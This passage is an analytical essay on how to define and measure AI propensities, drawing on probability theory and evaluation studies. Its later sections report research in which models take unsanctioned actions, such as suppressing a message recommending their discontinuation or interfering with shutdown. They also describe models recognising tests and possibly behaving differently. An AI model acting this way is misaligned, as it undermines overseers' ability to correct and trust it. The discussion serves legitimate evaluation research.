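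The agent's draw of 0.80 can be treated like the black urn. An evaluator who knows only the weights, prompt and settings should assign a probability of 0.731 to the agent asking. If she learns that the draw is above 0.5, the agent will ask only if the draw is between 0.5 and 0.731, so the probability falls to 0.231/0.5, or 0.462. If she learns that the draw is above 0.75, the probability is 0. Three evaluators who each had different information could therefore report different propensities for the same agent in the same run without making a mistake.

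Laplace derived probabilities from ignorance by dividing the possibilities into cases about which we are equally undecided and taking the share of cases in which the event occurs. He admitted that finding the right cases is delicate. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert gave a probability of 2/3 for at least one head in two tosses of a coin, because he counted three cases: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails. Laplace answered that the first case is two cases, since the second toss could go either way, which makes the probability 3/4.

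The physicist Jean Bricmont (2019), in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, defends a modern form of Laplace's rule. Among all the distributions that fit the available information, one should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy:

$$S(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For two seeds, equal probabilities give an entropy of 0.693, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.325. Someone who knows only that there are two possible seeds should therefore give each a probability of 1/2. If she chose any other probabilities, she would be claiming information she doesn't have. Bricmont calls such probabilities subjective because there are no true probabilities "out there", but he denies that they are arbitrary, since they depend on the information a person has.

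By the same rule, someone who knows only that the agent can either ask or delete should give each action a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows the scores, the temperature, and that the sampler compares a draw with a threshold should spread her uncertainty over the possible draws, which gives 0.731. On Bricmont's view, both have reasoned correctly. But it would be odd to say that both had found the agent's propensity, so anyone who reports an epistemic propensity needs to state whose information it reflects.

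### Ignorance of what a known program will do

Suppose an engineer has the weights, the prompt, the settings, the seed and the complete program, but hasn't run it. She doesn't know whether the agent will ask. Unlike the evaluator, she already has every fact about the machine that she could look up, and she could work out the answer by hand given enough time.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Even if we know what algorithm the computer runs, we may be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see or because the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't worked that out. We can remove the first kind of uncertainty only by observation, but we can remove the second, called logical uncertainty,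 by thinking longer.

Standard probability theory does not allow the engineer's uncertainty. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Let *A* be everything the engineer knows about the machine, which has probability 1 for her. On a machine that works as designed, *A* implies that the agent deletes the file. So the probability of deletion must also be 1, even though she hasn't done the calculation. If she assigns it 0.269, her probabilities are incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, by the same rule, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of every true statement about the digits of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

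The usual defence of the standard theory makes the problem worse. The defence is that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. Suppose the engineer sells a ticket for 27 cents that pays $1 if the agent deletes the file. A bookmaker who has already run the program and seen it delete the file will buy the ticket and is certain to gain 73 cents. By this standard, the engineer is irrational unless she already knows every logical consequence of what she knows.

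Some earlier writers proposed suspending the rule about *A* and *B* until the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*. This permits the engineer's 0.269, but it equally permits 0.9 or 0.01, so it doesn't determine which probability she should have before she finds the proof.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book standard, requiring only that nobody with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount by betting against the reasoner.

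The reasoner has access to a deductive process, which outputs a growing list of proved statements. By day *n*, for example, the list might include every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

Each day the reasoner also sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in statements, including statements that the process hasn't reached. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents for a share in "the agent asks in run 40" means that the reasoner gives this statement a probability of 75% and will buy or sell shares at that price.

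Traders then test the prices for mistakes. A trader is a rule that takes the day and the history of prices and returns a list of purchases and sales. It must produce its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which it would buy a statement and a price at which it would sell, there is one at which it does neither.

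Suppose the reasoner prices "the agent asks in run 40" at 0.75 and "the agent deletes the file in run 40" at 0.35. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.10 and pays out only $1, whichever the agent does, for a profit of 10 cents. If the reasoner made the same mistake every day, the trader's profits would grow forever.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the published theorems still leave open. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

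"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, which takes more of them into account each day, and sets each day's prices so that this large trader has nothing to gain.

This one criterion implies that prices become logically consistent in the limit, and that the reasoner learns to recognise patterns among mathematical statements long before it could check them one by one. In a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe this early recognition as outpacing the deductive process.

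The most important result for a deterministic agent concerns statements whose truth values look random to anyone with limited computing power. If late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor's probability that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10% as *n* grows. Arithmetic fixes each digit, but 10% is the best estimate available to a reasoner who can't calculate the digit in time. If a share pays $1 when the digit is a 7, a market that kept the price at 20 cents would lose an average of 10 cents on every share it bought.

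### When the engineer's uncertainty is about 73%

On an ideal machine, "the agent asks in run *n*" is also a mathematical statement once we specify the weights, prompt, settings and seed. Suppose that run *n* uses draw number 2ⁿ from a generator that can only be run one draw at a time. On day 20, the run uses draw number 1,048,576, but a trader limited to *n*³ steps on day *n* can take only 8,000. If such traders can find no pattern in the draws, and the agent asks in 73.1% of the runs, the price of "the agent asks in run *n*" will approach 0.731. The predictor's probability is then neither 0 nor 1, even though it already has the facts that determine every action.

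But the example depends on how quickly the runs become harder to calculate. If run *n* uses draw number *n* instead, a trader can run the program, and the prices will end up near 0 for the runs in which the agent deletes and near 1 for the rest. Most questions about real agents are more like this. An engineer with a copy of the file-deleting agent and its seed can resolve her logical uncertainty about its next action by running the copy, which takes about as long as the agent takes to act. Logical uncertainty matters in practice when a monitor has to approve an action faster than it could run a copy, or when the task is very long.

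Logical induction also does not give the engineer a probability for the next run. The criterion rules out unlimited profits, which a finite number of bad prices need not produce, so a logical inductor could price "the agent asks in run 1" at 0.02 and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, often after a very long time. They do supply a standard by which a long series of such probabilities can be right or wrong, even though every statement in the series was true or false from the start.

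### Randomness relative to computing power

If the right probability depends on how much someone can compute, it might still be objective, just as a distance is objective even though it depends on where one measures from. Cryptographers have an exact notion of this kind. According to *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced it to define secure encryption, and Andrew Yao then used it to define pseudo-randomness.

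Take two sources of strings of length *k*, *X* and *Y*, and a test that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. Let *x_k* be the probability that it answers 1 for a string from *X*, and *y_k* the probability that it does so for a string from *Y*. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test and every positive number *c*, the following holds once *k* is large enough:

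$$|x_k - y_k| < k^{-c}$$

So no fast test outputs 1 noticeably more often for one source than for the other. Statistical indistinguishability is much stricter. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) explains that it puts no limit on the test's computing power.

The two notions differ greatly for a generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, a tiny fraction, so an observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and would almost never mistake a truly random string for one of the generator's. If the generator is good, no observer with realistic computing power can tell its strings from truly random ones noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although much of cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

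The same reasoning makes the evaluator's ignorance harder to distinguish from the engineer's. Suppose the evaluator knows everything about the agent except its 128-bit seed, and watches it make 300 decisions, each with a fresh draw and a 0.731 threshold. Each decision carries about 0.84 bits of information, so the record carries about 252 bits, nearly twice as many as the seed. Almost certainly, only one seed fits the record, which therefore determines the agent's next decision. At first the evaluator lacked the information to identify the seed. Now she lacks only the computing power, so she should still expect the agent to ask with probability 0.731.

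*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to predictions about individual cases, such as a patient's probability of surviving for five years. It leaves open whether nature is deterministic. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient calculation on their records can distinguish the two groups. Then the best computationally feasible prediction is 1/2 for everyone. Observers with limited computing power couldn't distinguish the patients' outcomes from the results of fair coin tosses.

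Their definition compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Let *i* be a case, *o\** its real outcome and *p̃* the predictor. The simulated outcome *õ* is 1 with the probability that the predictor assigns to the case. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of tests and a tolerance *ε*, if every test *A* in the class satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i; \tilde p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i; \tilde p) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

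A predictor might give the file-deleting agent a 0.731 probability of asking about each file. Half the files are system files, and the agent asks about 90% of those and 56.2% of the others, so the predictor has the overall rate right. A simple test that outputs 1 whenever the file is a system file and the agent asked will output 1 in 45% of real cases but only 36.55% of simulated ones. With a tolerance of 0.05, the predictor fails because the gap is 0.0845. A predictor that gave 0.9 for system files and 0.562 for the others would pass this test.

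How strict the standard is depends on what the tester can access. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels. At the first, the tester sees only cases and outcomes. At the second, she also sees the prediction for each case. At the third, she can also ask for predictions about new cases, and at the fourth, she can read the predictor's code. At the second level, the standard is closely equivalent to multi-calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of cases with a prediction of 0.7 have the outcome, both overall and within each of many subgroups.

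At either of the first two levels, a predictor can meet the standard without being much more complex than the tests, however complicated nature is. The size it needs grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/*ε*², so halving the tolerance makes it about four times as large. Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, no bound this small is possible at the two higher levels.

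Whether a predictor passes all the tests in a class depends on the predictor and the cases, not on anyone's opinion. In that sense an evaluator's 0.731 can be objectively good enough for observers with a given amount of computing power. But a predictor that gave 1 to every run in which the agent asks and 0 to every other run would also pass, because its simulated outcomes would be identical to the real ones. The definition therefore gives no reason to single out 0.731 as the agent's real propensity.

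### Chance as a physical cost

In *Counting Steps*, Hagar and Sergioli (2018) also connect probability with computation, but they want to define probability without reference to ignorance. They object that if the probabilities in statistical physics are epistemic, the theory describes our judgments about gases and not the gases themselves. They propose that a probability measures how hard it is for a physical system to get from one state to another.

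On one account, the world is deterministic and each physical process is a computation that uses energy and time. A system's size and the power available limit which processes are feasible. The probability of a state is the share of those feasible processes that are compatible with the resources needed to reach it. A probability of 1 means that the system is practically in that state already, and a probability of 0 means that no computable process would bring it to that state. Easier transitions are therefore more probable, regardless of what anyone knows.

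This quantity is objective, but it doesn't seem to be the one that evaluators measure. The file-deleting agent does almost exactly the same work whether it asks or deletes. It computes the scores, compares the draw with a threshold and outputs a token. If more training raised the score for asking from 2 to 3, the softmax probability of asking at temperature 1 would rise from 0.731 to 0.881, but the number of steps wouldn't change. Hagar and Sergioli say that they are offering a new meaning of "probability", and that its agreement with the probabilities physicists use is so far a conjecture.

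The choice of weights is a problem for this view too. In a preliminary model, Hagar and Sergioli give nearly all the probability to states that are easy to reach. But they concede that one could just as well build a model that favours states that are hard to reach, and that only experience can decide between the two.

### Probabilities as outputs of a method

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, and abandons the search for a privileged one. A prediction method first turns a situation into an abstraction by selecting a few of its features, then turns the abstraction into a number. For example, a weather forecaster measures temperature and air pressure and enters them into a computer model, while a gambler considers only a die's symmetry. An evaluator who reports a probability of 0.731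 has kept the weights, prompt and settings, left out the random seed, and applied the softmax formula.

The predictor can be a procedure rather than someone with beliefs. A simple machine could take the measurements, calculate the probability and act on it, although it would be strange to say that the machine believed anything. The predictor's uncertainty then consists of what the procedure leaves out.

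What makes such numbers useful, according to Höltgen, is calibration on a finite set of events:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

The left side adds up the predictions for *d* events, and the right side counts how many of the events happen. Suppose a backup costs a developer $1 and an unprotected deletion costs her $3. She should make a backup whenever the probability of deletion is above 1/3. At a probability of 0.269, she doesn't make one, and over 1,000 runs she expects 269 deletions and a loss of $807, compared with $1,000 for backing up every time. If the predictions are calibrated on those runs, she will lose exactly $807. This is true whether or not each deletion was determined in advance, and she doesn't need to know which runs will end in a deletion.

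A developer who knew the seeds and ran the program beforehand would make 269 backups and spend only $269. Her predictions of 0 and 1 are calibrated too, since they also add up to 269. Calibration therefore can't show that either set of predictions gives the agent's true propensity. Höltgen holds that the agent has no true propensity. Methods can be better or worse for a purpose, and perfect prediction is always best where someone can achieve it.

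He also explains that some probabilities look like objective properties of things because they are stable. Nearly everyone who sees a roulette wheel settles on the same odds, and easily available information hardly changes them. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos. The agent's 0.731 is similarly stable while the seed stays hidden, but it disappears once someone reads the seed and calculates the draw.

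### Why the frequencies stay the same

If the agent runs 10,000 times with fresh seeds, it will ask for permission in about 7,310 of the runs. Another 10,000 runs will give about the same frequency, whether or not anyone observes them. Loewer's objection about gases applies here too, because people's lack of information can't make a program ask for permission.

Like Gallow, Bricmont accepts that ignorance causes nothing, but he thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how probabilistic explanation works. On his account, we explain an outcome by showing that we would have predicted it from the partial information we had. The law of large numbers links such predictions to frequencies. If an evaluator gives each run a probability of 0.731 and treats the runs as independent, she should be more than 99% sure that the number of requests in 10,000 runs will lie between 7,170 and 7,450.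 She had reason to expect a count of 7,310, so it should not surprise her. A count of 9,000 would need a special explanation, such as a faulty generator.

This reply works well for the evaluator who knows the scores. But someone who knows only that the agent can ask or delete gives each action a probability of 1/2, and if she also treats the runs as independent, she should be almost certain of a count near 5,000. Bricmont would say that her reasoning was valid and that the result shows one of her assumptions to be wrong, as a thousand tails in a row would show that a coin is not symmetrical. But then something about the machine must make one assumption right and the other wrong, and the law of large numbers can't tell us what it is, because the law takes the 0.731 as given.

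Höltgen faces a version of the same question, since he has to explain why a method that was calibrated in the past should stay calibrated. He answers partly by counting possible samples, most of which are not misleading. If a method's predictions for a large population of runs are too high by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4% of all samples of 500 runs would show an average error below 0.05. This helps only if the runs an evaluator has seen resemble future runs, which Höltgen admits no argument can guarantee.

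For the agent, the threshold and the way the generator mixes the seeds provide the missing explanation. Strevens and Myrvold appeal to facts of the same kind. Someone who holds the epistemic view must also rely on these facts to explain why the evaluator's 0.731 does better than the other person's 1/2. She can do so consistently, because the facts explain the count of 7,310 without giving any single run a chance of 0.731. In each run, the seed, the generator and the threshold together determine the outcome.

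## The view that a propensity is a rate across situations

On an ideal machine, a greedy agent always takes the same action on the same prompt. Developers can still describe one greedy agent as more inclined than another to delete files without asking, by comparing the two across many prompts. If an agent deletes files without asking in 12 of 400 scenarios, then its propensity to do so is 3%, on the view that a propensity is a rate across situations.

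This figure doesn't depend on chance or ignorance. Someone who knew exactly what the agent does in each scenario would still count 12 deletions in 400 scenarios. The configuration is the weights alone, greedy decoding is a stated condition, and the prompt varies.

### Dispositions as proportions

Philosophers have proposed similar accounts of dispositions. On the simplest, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two well-known counterexamples. A glass in packing material is fragile but wouldn't break when struck. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any he hears. Some philosophers respond by making the condition more specific, such as being dropped from exactly one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness.

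Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, reject this strategy. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at a particular angle and with a particular force. If the specific condition describes that fall, the block wrongly counts as fragile. Similarly, a crystal glass that survives only one peculiar kind of fall wrongly counts as not fragile if the condition describes that fall. The strategy also doesn't explain how one glass can be more fragile than another, since a conditional is either true or false.

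They propose instead that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the cases that fit those circumstances. Each case specifies everything that could causally affect the outcome. The block breaks in very few of these cases and the glass in most of them. If a second glass would break in even more cases, it is more fragile than the first.

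In a deterministic world, each of these cases has exactly one outcome, but the proportion can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Indeterminism is harder for the account. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. It is fragile, but there may be no kind of fall in which it definitely *would* break, so on this account the proportion seems to be zero. She suggests making the cases so specific that each includes the entire history of a world, before and after the fall, so that even a chancy fall has only one outcome in each case.

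The same step extends the view to an agent that samples. If a situation includes both the prompt and the draw, the agent does one definite thing in each situation. If the draws are evenly spread, then for the prompt with scores of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, the agent asks in 73.1% of situations. The softmax probability is then also a rate across situations, though these situations differ only in the draw.

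The proportion that counts as "suitable" varies a great deal. In one of Manley and Wasserman's examples, a man counts as disposed to become violent in the evening although he does so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter points out that if fragility means a disposition to break in any situation, the proportion may be below 1%, because a glass spends most of its time safely in a cupboard. She objects that "suitable" tells us very little if it covers nearly every proportion. A developer who publishes the 3% figure avoids this difficulty, but we can't use the account to decide whether 3% makes the agent "prone to deleting files" without knowing more about the context.

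### How the reference distribution changes the rate

The propensity to perform an action *a* can be written as

$$\text{Prop}(a) = \sum_s w(s)\,\mathbf{1}_a(s)$$

The sum runs over situations *s*. The weights *w(s)* add up to 1 and make up the reference distribution. The other factor, **1**ₐ(*s*), is 1 if the system performs the action in situation *s* and 0 if it doesn't.

If all 400 scenarios have equal weight, the rate is 3%. But suppose that 40 of the scenarios put the agent under time pressure, and that 10 of its 12 deletions fall among those 40. The agent then deletes in 25% of the scenarios with time pressure and in 2 of the other 360, or about 0.56%. If a developer expects half of all real tasks to involve time pressure, she should give those 40 scenarios half of the total weight:

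$$0.5 \times \frac{10}{40} + 0.5 \times \frac{2}{360} = 0.128$$

The rate has risen from 3% to 12.8%, although the agent acts exactly as before in every scenario.

A single task raises a related difficulty. Suppose a user in a hurry is about to give the agent a disk that contains a backup. Half of the 400 scenarios involve backups, as do half of those with time pressure, and the deletions are distributed as follows.

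| Class of scenarios | Deletions without asking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Backups | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Time pressure | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Backups under time pressure | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| This exact scenario | 0 or 1 of 1 | 0% or 100% |

The user's task belongs to all five classes, so it isn't clear which rate is the agent's propensity to delete her backup. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

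If we use the narrowest class, a greedy agent's rate is 0 or 1, because that class contains only the exact scenario. We could use the 45% instead because nobody has yet run the exact prompt, but then the figure reflects what the user doesn't know, as it does on the epistemic view. So the rate view handles single cases rather badly. It works better for a developer who will run the agent on a million disks, because there is a fact about what mixture of tasks her users will bring, even if she can only estimate it.

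### Different prompts and repeated runs

Agents that sample can have the same overall rate and still behave very differently. Suppose two agents each delete without asking in 20% of runs over a large set of scenarios. One always does so in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, while the other does so with probability 0.2 in every scenario.

A developer would want to treat these agents differently. If the first agent asks on its first run of a scenario, she can safely repeat that scenario as often as she likes. If the second agent asks on its first run, the probability that it deletes at least once in the next ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. She could make the first agent safe by keeping it away from the dangerous scenarios, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it might delete in any scenario.

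The difference also affects how precisely an evaluation can estimate the rate. *Strangers to Themselves* uses 24 conditions with 20 samples each. With that design, the standard error of the 20% estimate would be about 1.8 percentage points for the second agent. For the first it would be about 8 points, because 19 of the 20 runs in each scenario add no information. Only more scenarios would reduce this error. The variation in an agent's actions across seeds on one prompt is therefore a separate measurement from its rate across prompts.

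### The AI Security Institute's study of environmental factors

In *Propensity Inference*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute systematically varied the situation. They built 11 environments in which a model could take an unsanctioned action, meaning one it takes on its own that violates norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about AI. The researchers used language models to judge whether the action had occurred, following a specific description for each environment.

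They varied 12 factors, with a few exceptions in some environments. They call the first six strategic because these affect whether an unsanctioned action would serve a goal the model might have.

| Factor | What changes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the instructions give the model a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | Whether the model's goal conflicts with people's goals | 2 |
| Threat to AI | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none | 3 |
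| Action oversight | Whether people seem likely to review the model's actions | 2 |
| Action efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its effect | 2 |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | 8 |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | How strongly the instructions discourage unwanted actions | 5 |
| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 |
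| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 |
| Filler richness | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 2 |
| Date | The date on which the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Reasoning tag | The label that marks the model's written reasoning | 8 |

The researchers chose values for the factors independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They then fitted a logistic regression:

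$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}$$

Here *b* is a baseline for the model and environment, and *cᵢ(Fᵢ)* is the contribution of factor *i* at its current value. The Bayesian regression starts with a weak prior over *b* and the contributions, updates it on the samples, and gives each effect as an average with a 95% interval.

The contributions add up on the log-odds scale, where the odds of an action with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 33% to 50%. The researchers prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

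For the greedy agent, the odds of deletion are 10 to 30 under time pressure and 2 to 358 without it, so time pressure multiplies the odds by about 60. This ratio is the same whether the scenarios with time pressure carry a tenth or half of the weight. A relative effect therefore avoids part of the reference class problem, but not all of it. Time pressure multiplies the odds by about 146 for backups and by only about 9 for other files, so the overall ratio would generally change if the share of backups changed. A regression that adds up separate contributions assumes that no factor alters the effect of another.

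Goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions against unwanted actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in a given model and environment, it made unsanctioned actions more frequent. This consistency suggests a general tendency of the models rather than a quirk of one scenario. Whether the action would succeed made little difference. The researchers treat this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly guide the models, though they note that their scenarios often conveyed the prospect of success quite subtly.

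To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's fit. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve it by 60 units, the other factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 if they are included first and 50 if they are included last. The average is 55, so their share is 55%. In the actual data, their share was slightly more than half overall and between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Sensitivity to goal conflict seemed to increase, but with a lot of variation between models.

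These results mainly concern variation across prompts. In an environment with all 12 factors, the values in the table allow more than seven million combinations. The researchers took about 2,500 samples on average for each pair of model and environment, so two samples would hardly ever share a prompt. The data therefore can't show whether a model always misbehaves on a fifth of the prompts or misbehaves with probability 0.2 on each.

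### Why the researchers avoid absolute rates

In the same data, a model's overall rate depends heavily on the mixture of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each took an unsanctioned action in about 9% of their samples. GPT-5 did so in only one environment, where it had to compile a review and flag an incorrect automated decision, and its rate there was 30%. If all 11 environments count equally, GPT-5's rate falls to 2.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 9.4%. The pooled rates agree only because the researchers sampled some environments far more than others to reduce the uncertainty of their estimates. They don't present either the pooled or the equally weighted rate as a model's propensity.

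The researchers have a further reason for studying relative effects. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test. It may have a tendency to preserve itself, or a carefully built scenario may be able to push it into almost any behaviour. A rate of interference fits both explanations. If interference becomes much less frequent when the researchers remove only the threat, the first explanation gains support.

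The way the researchers built the environments also limits what can be inferred from absolute rates. The first versions typically produced no unsanctioned actions, so the researchers altered them until some appeared. This can bias comparisons too. If someone adjusts a scenario with a threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, they should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat had no influence, because they selected the first version for its high rate. To limit this bias, the researchers tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the scenarios are still not typical of ordinary use.

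### A scale with an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues want their scale of propensity not to depend on the mix of test items, so they describe each item by its ideal band, the range of positions *θ* at which a model would probably choose correctly. For example, one item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A very reckless model takes the third and a rather cautious one takes the first, so the item's ideal band runs from −3 to 1 on the scale of risk aversion.

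The probability of success on an item is the product of two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower limit *b_l* and one that falls at the upper limit *b_u*:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The steepness *a′* equals *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1, where *a* is a basic steepness and *r* is half the width of the band, so narrower bands have steeper sides. The factor *A* = 1/σ(*a′r*)² makes the probability exactly 1 at the middle of the band. With *a* = 1, the probability of success on the example item is 1 for a model at −1, 0.54 for a model at the upper limit of 1, and 0.17 for a model at 2. If the upper limit goes to infinity, only the rising curve remains, and the formula becomes a standard model of capability, in which more is always better.

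They tested four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice items, so that failures would reflect a tendency more than a lack of ability. They ran 12 models on these items, both without special instructions and with instructions that pushed the model to one of seven levels from −3 to +3. They then found the value of *θ* that best fitted the successes and failures.

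The estimates usually followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity, but there were exceptions such as Nemo on introversion (0.12). Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end. So *θ* is a property of the weights together with a system prompt, and its value can be very different for the same weights under different prompts.

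The researchers also checked whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a classifier on the abilities each question requires, then added the propensity bands. They scored it by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average score by between 0.016 and 0.019, depending on the level the models had been instructed to show. On six benchmarks not designed around propensities, adding the bands raised the score by 0.019 when the classifier had not seen the benchmark, and the score rose for 10 of 12 models. When the classifier had trained on items from the same benchmarks, the gain was a negligible 0.0015.

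These gains are small, but the approach partly answers the reference class problem. A rate from one benchmark applies only to that mixture of items, whereas a model's *θ* and the bands of a new set of items are enough to calculate an expected success rate for any weighting of those items. This works only if a single number summarises how the model behaves across situations, which the exceptions make doubtful for some models. The method also uses one outcome per item, so it measures variation across prompts but not across repeated runs. For a greedy model, a value such as 0.54 is more like the expected share of successes among items with similar bands, since it can't be the chance of success on a single item.

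### The 2026 battery and the EU Code of Practice

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extend this method to 28 propensities, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. These include temporal discounting, need for power, conscientiousness, altruism and conformity. They cite sources, including the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, that suggest considering propensities to explain and predict what AI systems do. They also find the term more flexible and less loaded than "alignment".

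The battery contains 8,376 multiple-choice items, which GPT-4o wrote from the researchers' prompts. GPT-5.1 then rated the band of each item without access to the intended band. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

Romero and colleagues stress that this checks consistency, because nobody knows the correct bands independently. They haven't yet estimated any system's propensity. The researchers also selected the contexts for the items, mostly high-risk ones such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so a plain success rate on the battery would depend on that selection.

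### Whether the rate describes the system or the test set

In the formula for the rate, only **1**ₐ(*s*) depends on the system. It records what the system does in each situation, and an evaluator's choice of weights can't change it. The rate summarizes this record under a particular weighting, so it describes the system and the test set together.

The choice of weighting can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a second greedy agent deletes without asking in 2 of the 40 scenarios with time pressure and in 14 of the other 360. With equal weights, its rate is 4%, higher than the first agent's 3%. If the scenarios with time pressure carry half the total weight, its rate is 4.4%, lower than the first agent's 12.8%. One agent's rate is at least as high as another's under *every* weighting only if it deletes in every scenario where the other does.

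Counting all possible situations equally doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that Manley and Wasserman's account has to compare infinite sets of cases, many of them the same size. A language model accepts only finitely many prompts if their length is limited. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a rate that weighted them equally would mostly describe how the model responds to gibberish.

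An alternative is to weight situations by how often they occur in actual use. This gives the figure a developer needs for planning, but it is odd to call that figure a disposition, because it can change when the agent hasn't. If users become less hurried, the agent's propensity to delete files falls, yet a glass doesn't become less fragile when its owners handle it more carefully. Many philosophers would therefore call the usage rate a forecast, and identify the disposition with something that stays the same when the users change, such as the effect of time pressure or a model's position on a scale. Those quantities depend less on the test set, but researchers still need one to estimate them.

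### Models that recognise tests

A further difficulty is that a model may notice that it is being tested. *Propensity Inference* searched models' written reasoning for unprompted mentions of this possibility, which it could do only for models whose reasoning was consistently readable. Among these, the Claude 4.5 models mentioned it most often. Goal conflicts and threats made such mentions more likely, but at most about doubled the odds, which was less than expected. The paper concludes that this awareness may make its results less applicable outside the test.

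The rate view can include whether an agent thinks it is being tested as one more feature of the situation. Suppose an agent deletes without asking in 1% of the scenarios it thinks are tests and 6% of those it thinks are real. If it recognises 80% of test scenarios, the evaluator measures a rate of 2%. If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in actual use is 5.75%. Each rate is correct for its own distribution of situations, but the evaluator would be wrong to use the first as an estimate of the second.

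Reweighting can correct for this only if she knows which scenarios the agent took for tests. She can't always learn that from its written reasoning, since a model might recognise a test and not mention it. She also can't assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one. The AI Security Institute's researchers point out that a contrived scenario may lead a model to play a role, and it could then misbehave more in the test than in real use.

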